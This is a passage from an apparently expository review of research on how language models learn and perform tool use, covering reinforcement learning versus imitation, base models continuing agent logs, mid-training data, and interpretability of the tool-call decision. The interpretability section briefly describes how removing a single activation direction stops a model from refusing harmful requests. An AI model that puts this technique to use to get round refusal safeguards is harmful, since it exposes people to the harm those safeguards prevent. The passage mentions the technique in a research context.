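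To test whether the trained model's solutions were new, they measured the probability the base model assigned to each one. These probabilities were as high as those of the base model's own most typical solutions. This part of the evidence comes from only two competition problems.

Distillation, which trains a model on the written reasoning of a stronger one, did widen the range of problems a model could solve. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. Distillation is next-token prediction on chosen text, so in these experiments models gained new abilities through prediction, while training with reward made existing abilities more reliable.

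If reinforcement learning in text doesn't raise pass@256, training alone is unlikely to explain the lead of Lin and Xu's model with Python. The interpreter probably accounts for much of that lead.

Yue and colleagues found no widening, and they suggest that one reason may be that the models they tested answered without interacting with anything. *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models*, a survey from April 2026, still described the boundaries of base models as "largely unbreached". It attributed this partly to the enormous number of possible actions and the rarity of rewards.

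### Searches that depend on each other

The problems an agent can solve depend on how many steps it can take in each attempt, as well as how many attempts it gets. To find the nationality of a film's director, an agent may need one search for the director's name and another to look that person up. It needs the first result to write the second search, so more attempts with only one search each may not help.

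Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, therefore measure PASS@(k,T), the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each attempt allows up to T rounds of tool use. If c of n recorded attempts at a problem with that limit succeeded, the estimate is

$$\text{PASS@}(k,T)=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

With one success in 64 attempts, this gives 1/64 for k = 1 and 1 for k = 64.

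Zhai and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and trained two versions on the same 200 questions from HotpotQA. They trained one to imitate 200 expert trajectories and the other by reinforcement learning, with a reward only for the correct answer. The tool was a search function that returned one of ten paragraphs, two of which contained the relevant facts. They then tested the original model and both trained versions on 100 problems of each of three types, with 64 attempts per problem and up to five searches per attempt. The table shows how many problems each model solved at least once.

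| Type of problem | Original model | After imitation | After reinforcement learning | Gained and lost through reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no tool | 84 | 89 | 84 | 3 gained, 3 lost |
| Comparison: two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 | 5 gained, 1 lost |
| Bridge: the second search depends on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 | 5 gained, 1 lost |

On the bridge questions, the model trained by reinforcement learning did slightly worse than the original with one attempt (33.5 percent compared with 36.3 percent) but better with 64 attempts. Yue and colleagues had found the reverse. The model trained by imitation lost seven bridge questions and gained three. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expanded what the agent can solve on tasks that require a series of searches in which later ones depend on earlier ones.

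The numbers are too small to support this firmly. If each of the six bridge questions that changed had been equally likely to change in either direction, a split at least as uneven as 5 to 1 would occur about 22 percent of the time. The loss from imitation is weaker evidence, since a split at least as uneven as 7 to 3 would occur by chance about a third of the time. The difference between the two trained models is stronger evidence. The model trained with reinforcement learning solved nine bridge questions that the imitation-trained model missed, and missed one that it solved. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 2 percent of the time.

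Other results also call for caution. Imitation training raised the mathematics score by five problems even though it included no mathematics, so changes of this size may not mean much. With 150 steps of training left, the reinforcement-learning model solved 78 bridge questions, only one more than the original model. Reinforcement learning also gained and lost as many comparison questions as bridge questions, so the data don't show that dependent searches make the difference.

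Sixty-four attempts are also too few to establish that a model can't solve a problem. A model that solves a problem 1 percent of the time has a 53 percent chance of failing all 64 attempts. The original model may therefore be able to solve the five bridge questions it never solved, but only rarely.

Small differences between tool-using models can also come from the set-up. Liu and colleagues found that changing only the random seed moved tool-calling scores on multi-turn conversations by up to about 3 points. Adding a few instructions to the prompt improved Qwen3-4B about as much as reinforcement learning typically does, or more. Zhai and colleagues' main comparison used one training run for each method.

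Imitation may have done badly because of the examples. Zhai and colleagues built the expert trajectories by filling in templates from HotpotQA's notes on which paragraphs contain the answer, so the "expert" always searched for the right title. This kind of hidden knowledge produces self-delusion, because the examples include no failed searches. The imitating model also varied its searches much less, averaging 15 different sequences in 64 attempts, compared with 40 for the original model and 46 after reinforcement learning. Yue and colleagues' distilled model shows that imitation can widen the range of problems a model solves when the examples contain a capable model's reasoning.

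Zhai and colleagues' analysis suggests that reinforcement learning worked by reweighting outputs the original model could already produce. The original model gave fairly high probability to the trained model's searches, and somewhat lower probability to its reasoning about the results. On the five newly solved bridge questions, the original model usually found the right name with its first search but then repeated the question, wrote too narrow a query or picked out the wrong name. The trained model was more likely to copy the name directly into the next search.

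The original model had already been post-trained to follow instructions, so the experiment measures what further training adds to such a model, not how much the model learned from pretraining alone.

### Reweighting over many steps

More recent evidence that training widens what a model can solve covers more models and training methods. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (November 2026) reports that trained agents consistently outperformed their starting models as the number of attempts grew. This held for three reinforcement-learning algorithms and several models, on tasks that included a game of crossing a frozen lake without falling into holes. At least one of the starting models, a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, had already had extensive post-training.

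This result is compatible with reweighting. If training raises the chance of getting each step right, say from 10 to 90 percent, the gain compounds over a long task, as in the earlier 20-step example.

| Steps in the task | Before: 1 attempt | Before: 256 attempts | After: 1 attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 92% | 81% |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | about 1 in 40 million | 35% |

On the two-step task, the untrained model catches up with the trained model if it gets enough attempts, as in Yue and colleagues' experiments. On the ten-step task, no realistic number of attempts would be enough, even though the untrained model can already perform each step. Reinforcement learning couldn't start with the ten-step task, because every attempt would fail, but the model could learn the steps on shorter tasks.

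The arithmetic is only an illustration, and it doesn't explain why base models caught up on mathematics problems, which can also take many steps. But it shows why "reweighting" and "new ability" shouldn't be treated as opposites for agents. A model that can perform every step separately but almost never all of them in order can't do the task in practice, and training that makes each step reliable can enable it to.

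### Running code for a reward

Reward alone can also teach a base model to use a tool more often. In *ToRL*, Li, Zou and Liu (2025) gave a Python interpreter to two Qwen2.5-Math base models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and trained them on 28,740 competition problems without demonstrations of tool use. A correct final answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1, whether or not the model had used code.

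Over the first 100 training steps, the share of responses containing code rose from 40 to 80 percent. More of the code ran without errors, and the models wrote less useless code. In one example from late in training, Python returned an error because the program treated a number as a list, and the model rewrote the program and reached the right answer. The 7-billion-parameter model solved 43.3 percent of the 30 AIME 2024 problems, 14 points (about four problems) more than a version trained by reinforcement learning without an interpreter.

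An extra penalty for code that failed to run did not improve the results. Li and colleagues suspect that the penalty encouraged the models to write very simple programs. They also excluded the interpreter's output from the training loss, so the models didn't learn to predict what Python would return.

The prompt asked the models to combine reasoning "with programs", and 40 percent of their responses already contained code at the start of training. Reinforcement learning doubled that share and made the models better at using code.

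*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of how errors in rewards affect training, describes another reason for caution. When researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, its score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers. Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so the model can't have learned the mathematics from them.

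A detail of the training algorithm may have amplified the model's existing tendency to reason in code. The model may also have already seen the test problems. Given the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, it could reconstruct the rest in 54.6 percent of cases, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. The gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, and Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse. Li and colleagues used models from the same Qwen family, so part of the increase in code may be specific to how that family was pretrained.

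*Agent RL Scaling Law* (2025) also trained base models with a Python interpreter and rewards for outcomes. As training went on, the models' use of code, the quality of that code and the accuracy of their answers all changed predictably. But in most of the successful solutions that used Python, the model ran code only once. This is closer to PAL, where the model writes one program to get an answer, than to an agent that spends hours responding to the results of its actions.

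## 2025 to 2026: how much tool use a model can do before post-training

Training an agent with GRPO only works if the model already succeeds some of the time. How often a base model succeeds is the most direct evidence on Origin, the question of where the ability to use tools comes from. Little such evidence existed until late 2026, because agent harnesses are built for models that follow instructions and write calls in an exact format, while a base model only continues the text it receives.

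Qin, Xi and colleagues (2025) concluded in *APTBench* that testing base models on whole agent tasks was "not feasible", so they tested them on pieces of such tasks. They took records of people and agents completing tasks successfully, cut them off partway and asked the models what came next. For some questions the model had to write the exact next command, and for others it had to pick the best plan from a list whose wrong options another language model had written. When the task was to install research software, the 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 got 19.9 percent of the next commands right, the 4-billion version got 31.6 percent, and Kimi K2, with a trillion parameters, got 40.7 percent.

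Averaged over all the software questions, the two Qwen3 models scored 24.3 and 38.8 percent, and an 8-billion-parameter version scored 41.6. Qin and colleagues interpret the jump between the two smallest models as evidence of a minimum size for agent ability, but their other results make this doubtful. Llama 3.2 and SmolLM3, with about 3 billion parameters each, scored 22.7 and 24.3 percent, no better than the much smaller Qwen3 model. The researchers attribute Qwen3 4B's lead over models of similar size to pretraining data suited to agents. If data can make a difference of 14 points, a similar gap between two Qwen3 models is weak evidence of a minimum size.

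They also found that ordinary tests had become poor predictors of agent ability. Six base models scored within two points of each other on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but their post-trained versions differed by 30 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real open-source software bugs. In 2024, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto had found a link between ordinary scores and agent scores. That link may have weakened as some developers began training specifically for agent tasks.

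### Continuing another agent's log

A year later, members of the same group had base models carry out whole tasks. Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, left the models' weights unchanged and adapted the harness, so that acting became a matter of continuing a document. On SWE-bench Verified, a run goes as follows:

1. The harness gives the base model the task and the first three steps of another model's attempt at it. That model is post-trained (Kimi K2.5, GLM-5.2 or MiniMax M2.7). Each step consists of a thought, a command and the command's output.
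2. The harness adds the heading "Thinking". The base model writes a thought, then a command between two tags, such as `cat tests/test_models.py` to display a file of tests. Generation stops at the closing tag.
3. The harness runs the command, adds the output between another pair of tags, and returns to step 2. A run can last up to 30 steps.
4. If the model tries to submit its work before editing any source file, the harness refuses and adds a hint that it should edit at least one. If the model repeats a command without making progress, the harness skips the command and suggests a different approach. Each type of failure earns one hint, and a second failure of the same type ends the run.

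WebGPT needed thousands of demonstrations to continue a log of this kind, whereas here the model gets three steps. The researchers checked that these steps did not reveal the solution, and they avoided longer openings because some contained parts of it.

They ran six base models eight times on each of the 500 tasks, using two versions of the harness based on the existing programs SWE-agent and OpenHands. The table gives percentages of tasks solved, except in the fourth column, which gives a number of tasks.

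| Base model | SWE-agent, 1 attempt | SWE-agent, 8 attempts | Tasks solved all 8 times | OpenHands, 1 attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 7.12 | 23.00 | 0 | 4.67 |
| Qwen3 30B | 7.38 | 24.20 | 0 | 4.00 |
| GLM-4.5 | 15.97 | 41.40 | 4 | 19.73 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 21.85 | 46.60 | 16 | 32.95 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 34.23 | 56.20 | 67 | 39.23 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 37.70 | 59.40 | 82 | 37.52 |

The best of these models fixed more than a third of the bugs on the first attempt, about half as many as Claude Opus 4.5 fixed in late 2025 with full post-training. The models were inconsistent, though. Qwen3.5 35B solved 281 tasks at least once in eight attempts but only 67 every time. The models also completed some tasks outside software repair. On the first attempt, they scored 12.5 to 26.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, and 14.6 to 29.4 percent on BrowseComp-Plus, which requires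 searching through documents. On the software tasks, they appeared to search online for the published fix in only 17 of 24,000 runs.

### Format, opening steps and brief fine-tuning

The format in which the harness wrote the log made a large difference. Qin and colleagues compared four formats on a sample of 100 tasks, using the same weights and tools. The first put the whole interaction in JSON. The other three used Markdown, which marks headings and code in plain text with simple symbols; XML, which encloses each part in named tags; and a combination of Markdown and XML.

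| Format of the log | Qwen3.5 35B, % solved | MiMo-V2.5, % solved |
|---|---|---|
| JSON | 4.33 | 14.67 |
| Markdown | 21.67 | 30.67 |
| XML | 27.00 | 38.00 |
| Markdown for thoughts, XML for commands and results | 33.00 | 42.00 |

Anyone who tested Qwen3.5 only with JSON would have concluded that it could hardly act at all. Qin and colleagues chose the combined format because it resembles technical documents and command-line logs, which are common in pretraining text. The result makes GPT-3's zero on METR's longer tasks even harder to interpret, because nobody gave GPT-3 a format chosen to suit a base model.

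The three opening steps helped too. Without them, Qwen3.5 solved 24 percent of the sample and MiMo 28 percent, so the steps account for roughly a quarter to a third of their usual scores. Part of that help may come from work the steps do for the base model, such as listing the project's files or opening relevant ones, rather than from the format.

To see how much the models gained from learning the format properly, the researchers fine-tuned four of them on the same 70,000 examples. Qwen3.5 35B improved from 34.2 to 37.5 percent, Qwen3 30B from 7.4 to 19.6, and Gemma 4 from 7.1 to 18.7. The log method therefore seems to bring out most of what the strongest model can do after light training, but probably underestimates the weaker ones. The examples may also have taught the weaker models something new.

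### Tool calls first, finished tasks later

Since the six models come from different developers, comparing them doesn't show which part of pretraining matters. Qin and colleagues therefore also took a 30-billion-parameter model they had trained themselves and tested versions saved at nine points over five stages of pretraining.

After the first stage, which used general text, 79.78 percent of the model's tool calls were valid. The second stage used better-quality text, including questions with answers and examples of following instructions, but no records of agents at work. The share of valid calls rose to 97.06 percent, and the harness could parse 99.41 percent of the model's turns. If tool use is defined narrowly as writing a call that the software can execute, the model had almost nothing left to learn before it trained on any records of agents.

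The model was still a poor agent. Only 36.33 percent of its runs produced a patch that could be applied to the existing code, and 10.15 percent fixed the bug. Both figures rose sharply in the third stage, which introduced data resembling agent trajectories.

| Stage of pretraining | Agent trajectories | Longest training text, in tokens | Tasks solved at the end, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | no | 8,000 | 10.15 |
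| 3 | yes | 32,000 | 27.30 |
| 4 | yes | 128,000 | 29.95 |
| 5 | yes | 256,000 | 30.65 |

In stage 3, the share of runs with a usable patch reached 63.88 percent. The model also tested its work more often and got stuck repeating commands less often. It had little room to improve at writing valid calls, so the gain came mainly from how it used them.

Trajectories may not explain the whole improvement, because the training texts became four times longer at the same time. A run of up to 30 steps can easily exceed 8,000 tokens, and the researchers had to extend the stage 2 model's context beyond the length it had trained on. Stages 4 and 5 made the texts eight times longer again and added only about 3 points, so lengths beyond 32,000 tokens were probably not the main obstacle, but the increase from 8,000 to 32,000 may still have mattered. Separating the two causes would require training the stage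 2 model on longer texts without trajectories.

Pretraining without added agent records, plus three example steps and up to two hints, was enough for the model to solve 10.15 percent of these tasks. The tasks involve real bugs, which are hard to fix by luck.

### After a failed test

Qin and colleagues also compared two of the base models with their post-trained versions. The figures are percentages of runs, except for the third row, which covers only cases where a test had failed.

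| | Qwen3.5 35B, base | Qwen3.5 35B, post-trained | MiMo-V2.5, base | MiMo-V2.5, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved the task | 34.23 | 49.40 | 37.70 | 74.00 |
| Tested its work | 85.90 | 96.80 | 76.80 | 99.77 |
| Edited the code again after a failed test | 31.80 | 63.78 | 28.28 | 57.27 |
| Submitted its work explicitly | 20.57 | 52.17 | 26.81 | 89.02 |
| Produced no patch | 22.63 | 13.04 | 34.67 | 1.60 |

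The base models usually ran tests, but when a test failed, they revised their code less than a third of the time. The self-delusion argument could explain this, since a predictor may treat its own patch as if an expert had written it. There are other possible explanations, such as runs reaching the 30-step limit. Post-training roughly doubled how often models revised their code and had an even larger effect on submission. Qwen3.5's base model solved more tasks than it submitted, so the harness must have graded edits the model never declared finished.

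The two base models also failed in different ways. On the sample of 100 tasks, Qwen3.5 wrote a patch more often, but only 43.6 percent of its patches were correct, and many broke something else or changed the wrong part of the program. MiMo often kept exploring without editing anything, but 63.3 percent of its patches were correct. A single score for "agent ability" does not show these differences, and the same post-training could help one model by making it act sooner and another by making it act more carefully.

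Qin and colleagues call the comparison descriptive because the two versions of each model ran under different conditions. The base models used the adapted harness, with an opening written by another model and hints when they got stuck, while the post-trained models used the ordinary SWE-agent harness. The harness could explain some of the difference in submissions, for example. The help the base models received may also make post-training look less valuable than it was.

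With that caution, the results suggest that post-training improves some models more than others. Qwen3.5's base model solved 56.2 percent of the tasks in eight attempts, more than the post-trained version solved in one. This is consistent with post-training mainly making existing abilities more reliable, as Yue and colleagues found for mathematics. But MiMo's post-trained version solved 74 percent in one attempt, well above its base model's 59.4 percent in eight. More attempts by the base model might close that gap, but nobody has reported enough of them to tell.

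### Reasoning without tools

Work at the Russian company Yandex provides some evidence that not just any demanding text would have produced the jump in stage 3. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes an 80-billion-parameter model that went through 17.5 trillion tokens of general pretraining and then a stage of training on long, difficult solutions. In an early experiment, this stage contained reasoning about mathematics and programming but no tool use. The team then gave this model and a Qwen base model the same short fine-tuning on agent tasks. The Yandex model "substantially underperformed" on most agent benchmarks, though the report gives no figures. Adding tool-use records to pretraining substantially narrowed the gap, and on some tasks the new model equalled or overtook Qwen. The new model also trained more stably in later reinforcement learning and ended at a higher level.

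The released model's final stage included both reasoning and tool use. The team compared versions from before and after this stage, again giving each the same fine-tuning. The score rose from 31.0 to 54.2 percent on SWE-bench Verified and from 15.7 to 23.6 on VitaBench, which simulates services such as deliveries. In a separate experiment, adding software-engineering records alone raised a bug-fixing score by 3 points, so practice in reasoning may account for much of the 23-point gain. Together, these results show that reasoning helps an agent considerably but can't replace examples of tool use.

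Brief fine-tuning apparently made up for much of what the earlier version lacked in mathematics, but not for what it lacked in repairing software. Before fine-tuning, the final stage raised the share of problems solved within 32 attempts at HMMT, a student mathematics competition, from 24.3 to 96.9 percent. After both versions received the same fine-tuning, the later one led by only 3.8 points, though this was measured on a single attempt. In software repair, it still led by 23 points.

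### Documents about tools and records of their use

Developers often use the term mid-training for a stage like Yandex's. It uses the same next-token loss as the rest of pretraining, but on text chosen for a particular ability. In *MidTool*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) varied this text while keeping everything else the same. They built a 20.3-billion-token collection from web pages, PDFs and code that deal with tools, and added synthetic examples. Some were questions and short tool-using exchanges made from the documents. The others were longer trajectories, mostly built from the definitions of real tools.

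They trained Qwen3 4B on some or all of this collection, then fine-tuned every version on the same 100,000 tool-use examples. The table shows results on BFCL, a function-calling test, with a separate column for conversations that require calls over several turns.

| Text added before fine-tuning | BFCL overall, % | Several turns, % |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.73 | 15.50 |
| General mid-training text, similar amount | 43.10 | 16.13 |
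| Documents about tools | 42.30 | 13.90 |
| Documents and examples made from them | 44.66 | 21.00 |
| Documents and trajectories | 47.59 | 18.75 |
| Everything | 50.25 | 26.63 |

Documents about tools helped no more than general text, and didn't help at all on the longer conversations. The large gains came from examples of tools in use. The versions trained without these examples also received extra training, so this comparison isolates the value of the examples better than the jump in Qin and colleagues' stage 3 does, although it used a smaller model and an easier test.

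The collection also made reinforcement learning more effective. Without it, reinforcement learning left the 4-billion-parameter model's overall score almost unchanged, at 39.51 percent. With it, the score rose from 50.25 to 54.18 percent. An 8-billion-parameter model lost about 2 points without the collection and gained 4 with it. These results are consistent with reinforcement learning needing some early successes. But on τ²-Bench, where the model has to help simulated customers, reinforcement learning improved the models with or without the collection, so the collection was not strictly necessary. Neither kind of training helped with web search on a third test, MCP-Universe, where every version scored zero.

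*SPT* (Sun, Li and Cheng, 2026) reaches a different conclusion about which kind of text works best. Sun, Li and Cheng trained on skills, which are packages of instructions for an agent on how to do a particular job. For instance, a skill for comparing two versions of a web page instructs the agent to establish the current number of visitors first and refers it to a guide for choosing a sample size, but contains no record of anyone doing the job. They collected 38,040 skills, about 348 million tokens, and compared them with the same amount of general text and the same amount of agent trajectories from AgentBank, an older collection.

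The experiments covered three models of 1.6 to 7 billion parameters, each with two kinds of fine-tuning. In all six cases, adding skills gave the highest average score on four tool-use tests, 9.11 to 24.96 points above fine-tuning alone. For the largest model, fine-tuned on function calls, the average was 28.5 percent with no extra text, 33.3 with general text, 44.1 with trajectories and 53.5 with skills.

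Sun and colleagues suggest that a skill states the reusable procedure directly, whereas a model has to infer it from a trajectory. A simpler possibility is that the skill packages match the tests better. Of these packages, 36 percent concern code and software, which is probably closer to what the tests cover than the household tasks in simulated homes that make up about 44 percent of the AgentBank sample. The tests also don't include long interactive tasks, so they may measure knowledge of tools more than the ability to use them over many steps. Skills seem to work better when mixed with general text. In the smallest model, a mixture of 30 percent skills and 70 percent general text scored 38.6 percent, compared with 22.1 percent for skills alone and 15.6 percent for general text alone.

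The finding the two papers share matters more for Origin. In both, a model became much better at using tools without acting or receiving a reward, because it learned to predict tokens that someone had chosen to teach tool use.

### What base models have already read

This makes the scores of base models harder to interpret. In 2020, language models learned almost entirely from ordinary text before post-training, but this is no longer the case. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes an agent model called ROME, whose developers continued the pretraining of a Qwen3 model on about 500 billion tokens of software tasks and related reasoning, then on about 300 billion tokens of trajectories. Both stages used next-token prediction and came before supervised fine-tuning.

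Much of this material also comes from models that had already been through post-training. Claude and a large Qwen model, among others, produced ROME's trajectories, and versions of GPT-5 wrote many of MidTool's. Yandex included trajectories from its own reinforcement-learning runs. If reinforcement learning teaches one model to revise its code after a failed test, the next base model can learn to do the same by predicting the first model's records. The second model was trained only to predict text, but part of its ability comes from the rewards the first model received for acting. Such a result supports the view that next-token prediction can pass on the ability to act from one model to another, but not that it would have produced that ability from text written by people.

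It is unclear how far this affects the six models in Qin and colleagues' main test. Qwen3 30B and Qwen3.5 35B are similar in size, but under SWE-agent, Qwen3 solved 7.38 percent of the tasks and Qwen3.5 solved 34.23 percent. These figures are close to the scores of Qin and colleagues' own model before and after training on trajectories. A large addition of agent data between the two Qwen generations would explain the difference, but so would better code, longer texts or more training in general.

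Developers can also add agent records to training data without meaning to, since people publish them online. Sun and colleagues write that complete examples of tool use are rare in naturally collected text, but fragments such as command-line sessions, bug reports and manuals are much more common. The combined Markdown and XML format presumably draws on these fragments. The amount of text written for agents is also growing quickly. Sun and colleagues counted 170,226 skills in one public registry in February 2026 and 1,640,440 in June. Alibaba released Qwen3.5 in February, before that growth, but a model trained on a later copy of the web could learn from a great deal of text written for agents even if its developers never selected any.

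The model in the training-stage study is less exposed to this problem because its developers know they added no trajectories before stage 3, though they can't be as sure about what was already in their web text. The prompt also supplies agent behaviour, since it begins with three steps by a post-trained model. Without those steps, Qwen3.5 and MiMo still solved about a quarter of the sampled tasks, but Qin and colleagues did not report that test for the early stages of their own model.

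### A model that stops at 1930

One way to exclude modern agent records is to train on text from before computers. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a model trained on English text published before 1931. According to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), talkie is one of the largest models of this kind, with 13 billion parameters and 260 billion tokens of books, newspapers, patents and other documents. Its developers used conventional software to read the scanned pages, because newer systems based on language models can insert modern facts into old text. They also trained a second model on modern web text, with the same architecture and amount of computation (Hugging Face, *talkie 13b*).

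The old-text models can write a little Python when their prompt contains examples. In one problem from HumanEval, a standard programming test, talkie had a function that shifts every letter five places along the alphabet and had to write one that reverses it. It repeated the same line but changed the plus sign before the 5 to a minus. The edit is tiny, and the test was generous because Levine and colleagues gave the models 100 attempts at each problem. But the result shows that a model can pick up the rules of an unfamiliar notation from its context, as a base model must when a harness shows it three steps of a log.

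Both twins have since become software agents through fine-tuning on SWE-smith, a collection of agents' attempts to repair programs. The old-text model trained on 100,000 of these attempts, then solved an average of 20 of 446 tasks from SWE-bench Verified per run (4.48 percent), according to Hugging Face's *talkie-1930-coder*. The web-trained twin solved 5.75 percent, or about 26 tasks, according to Featherless' *talkie-web-coder*. The old-text model's results varied from 16 to 23 tasks between runs, so the difference between the twins may not be much more than chance.

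These results show that a model can learn to repair a few real programs even if its pretraining text never mentioned computers, let alone tool calls. The model pretrained on old text learned everything it knew about software from fine-tuning, so training a model to imitate agents is enough to produce some ability to act, even when the pretraining text is very far removed from software.

The twins' results don't show that modern text contributes little in general, because the web-trained twin is also a weak model. Yandex's model trained on 67 times as many tokens. Hugging Face's *mini-coder-1.7b* describes a much smaller model that reaches 18.6 percent on SWE-bench Verified after training on 400,000 trajectories, though the comparison is rough because the training data differs. The twins were also tested after fine-tuning, so their results don't show what either base model could do by continuing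 a log.

A better test of Origin would use a large model trained on modern text from before agents became common. The nearest examples are GPT-J, which wrote useful tool calls for Toolformer in 2023 after seeing a few demonstrations, and PaLM, which completed short tasks with ReAct the year before. Both had finished pretraining before records of language-model agents spread online. Neither had to do anything like fixing a bug in a large program over 30 steps, and the base models that now fix a third of such bugs all date from 2026.

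## 2026: what happens inside a model when it decides to call a tool

In 2026 several groups studied what networks compute just before they call a tool. This research addresses Operation, the question of whether a network does anything besides predict tokens when it acts, which can't be settled by success and refusal rates.

Their methods rely on how these networks are built. For every token in its context, the network holds a list of several thousand numbers, here called the state at that position. Each layer updates the state by adding to its numbers. After the last layer, the state at the final position determines the probability of every possible next token.

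### One verb and one token

In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) worked mainly with Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers. Every tool call this model makes begins with the same special token. When its reasoning mode is off, the model calls a tool if that token is the most probable first token, and otherwise replies in words.

The researchers gave the model a tool for writing files and a request such as "Write the function body in solve.py", followed by a description of the function. The model opened a tool call, but when they changed only the verb, from "Write" to "Discuss", it replied in text. They built 500 such pairs of prompts from programming problems, using 300 to find the mechanism and 200 to test it. They kept only pairs in which the verb changed the decision, so their results on these prompts cover clear-cut cases.

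To find where the verb has its effect, they used activation patching, which copies part of one run into another:

1. Run the "write" prompt and save the state at one layer and one position.
2. Run the "discuss" prompt and overwrite the state at the same place with the saved one.
3. Let the remaining layers finish, and check whether the first token is now the marker.

Patching worked at the verb's position in the early layers and at the prompt's final position in later layers. At layer 24, replacing the state at the final position produced a call on every held-out "discuss" prompt.

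A patched state also carries information about the particular programming problem. To isolate what the pairs have in common, Gong and colleagues subtracted one state from the other in each pair and averaged the results:

$$\mu=\frac{1}{300}\sum_{i=1}^{300}\left(h_i^{\text{write}}-h_i^{\text{discuss}}\right)$$

Here *h* is the state at layer 24 and the final position. Suppose each state had only two numbers, and two pairs gave the differences (5, 2) − (1, 2) = (4, 0) and (6, 4) − (2, 5) = (4, −1). The average difference is (4, −0.5). The first number consistently separates "write" from "discuss", while the second mostly reflects the problem.

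Gong and colleagues call the average the tool-call vector. Adding it to the state made the network call the tool on every held-out "discuss" prompt, and subtracting it stopped every call on "write" prompts. Adding it also raised the marker's score, which the network uses to compute the marker's probability, from 25.1 to 32.5, close to the 32.3 it has on "write" prompts. In a separate test, adding a random vector of the same length at this layer produced calls on 18.7 percent of "discuss" prompts, so a small part of the effect may come simply from disturbing the state.

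### Other tools and longer runs

The vector came from programming requests, but it also worked for web search, database queries and email. Its length was adjusted for each tool, but its direction stayed the same. On 100 new pairs for each tool, adding it always produced a call and removing it always prevented one. Removing it also stopped 93.1 percent of calls on requests without a command, such as "Is it true that...?"

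The effect was weaker in long customer-service conversations from τ²-Bench, which contained 5,385 to 15,690 tokens and offered 16 to 43 tools. Removing the vector suppressed 36.7 percent of calls, and adding it turned 70.0 percent of text replies into calls. Random vectors changed at most 1.5 percent of decisions. The researchers did not adjust the vector's length for these conversations, which may explain part of the weaker effect. Earlier calls may also make another call likely in ways the vector doesn't capture.

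### A tendency to call, and what suppresses it

Gong and colleagues found that the vector mostly reflects a signal that words like "discuss" switch on to prevent a call, rather than a signal to act switched on by words like "write". Their prompts contained a role instruction, a description of the tool and a template showing how to write a call. They removed these parts in turn and measured the probability of a call for neutral verbs, such as "handle" or "consider", and for verbs like "discuss".

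| Parts of the prompt kept | Neutral verb | "Discuss" and similar |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.85 | 0.004 |
| No format template | below 0.000001 | below 0.000001 |
| No tool description | 0.95 | 0.41 |
| Format template only | 1.00 | 0.995 |

With only the format template, the model almost always opened a tool call, even though the prompt described no tool and asked only for discussion. The template creates the tendency to call, and the tool description helps the model tell which requests need the tool. The tendency also depends on the prompt containing a task, since greetings and unrelated questions produced no calls.

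The effect of each verb depends on the tool. "Review" led to a call in 4 percent of cases when the tool wrote files, but in all cases when the tool submitted reviews. The model therefore responds to how well the request fits the tool, so a list of trigger words would not explain when it calls one.

To see how the suppression works, the researchers used transcoders, auxiliary networks that break a layer's calculation into many features, each active on certain kinds of text. In layers 20 to 23, features more active on "discuss" prompts accounted for about two thirds of the total contribution they measured, and features more active on "write" prompts accounted for the rest. One of the suppressing features is linked to words such as "none", "neither" and "nothing". Switching off five of the suppressing features, out of 655,360 features in these layers, raised the share of "discuss" prompts that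 led to a call from 3.0 to 25.5 percent. Most of these prompts still got a text reply, so other parts of the network must also help suppress calls.

Gong and colleagues compare this with refusal. Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that removing a single direction from a model's states stops the model from refusing harmful requests, while adding that direction makes it refuse harmless ones. In both cases the model tends to go ahead unless a compact signal stops it. This similarity doesn't show that refusing and declining to call a tool share any features. If they don't, that might help explain why refusals in chat often fail to carry over to tool calls.

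The same pattern appeared in all seven models the researchers tested (five Qwen models, Mistral Small 3.2 and Granite 3.3), with suppression outweighing promotion by a factor of 1.3 to 3.3. The vector was less reliable at controlling some models, especially Granite, where it changed only 43 percent of decisions with new tools.

### The machinery of ordinary prediction

These findings count against a difference in Operation. The network chooses between the marker and ordinary words for the next position, using the same layers and states that produce the rest of its text. The researchers also looked for a small circuit responsible for calls and found 18 components that could reproduce the decision. But random sets of 18 components did almost as well, and a second method had to keep 100,000 connections to recover 81 percent of the effect. A separate tool-calling module would probably have been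 easier to isolate.

Some parts are specialised, however. One late feature responds to the boundaries of tool descriptions and makes the marker that opens a tool call more likely. A text predictor would also be expected to have features that recognise a piece of notation and predict what follows it, so this feature does not show that the model has separate machinery for acting. A stronger test would compare opening a tool call with other choices of format, such as starting a table or a block of code, and check how many components they share.

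The experiments also cover only a small part of acting. They examine the first token of a reply with reasoning switched off, whereas many agents reason at length before each action. They don't test whether the model picks a suitable tool, fills in the right values or plans several steps ahead. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) goes a little further, using records of multi-step runs to train simple classifiers that estimate, before each action, whether a tool is needed and how risky the action is. These classifiers still assess only one action at a time. A network that calls tools by ordinary prediction could still be part of an agent, because whether a system is an agent depends on what the whole system does.

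### Calling a tool and needing one

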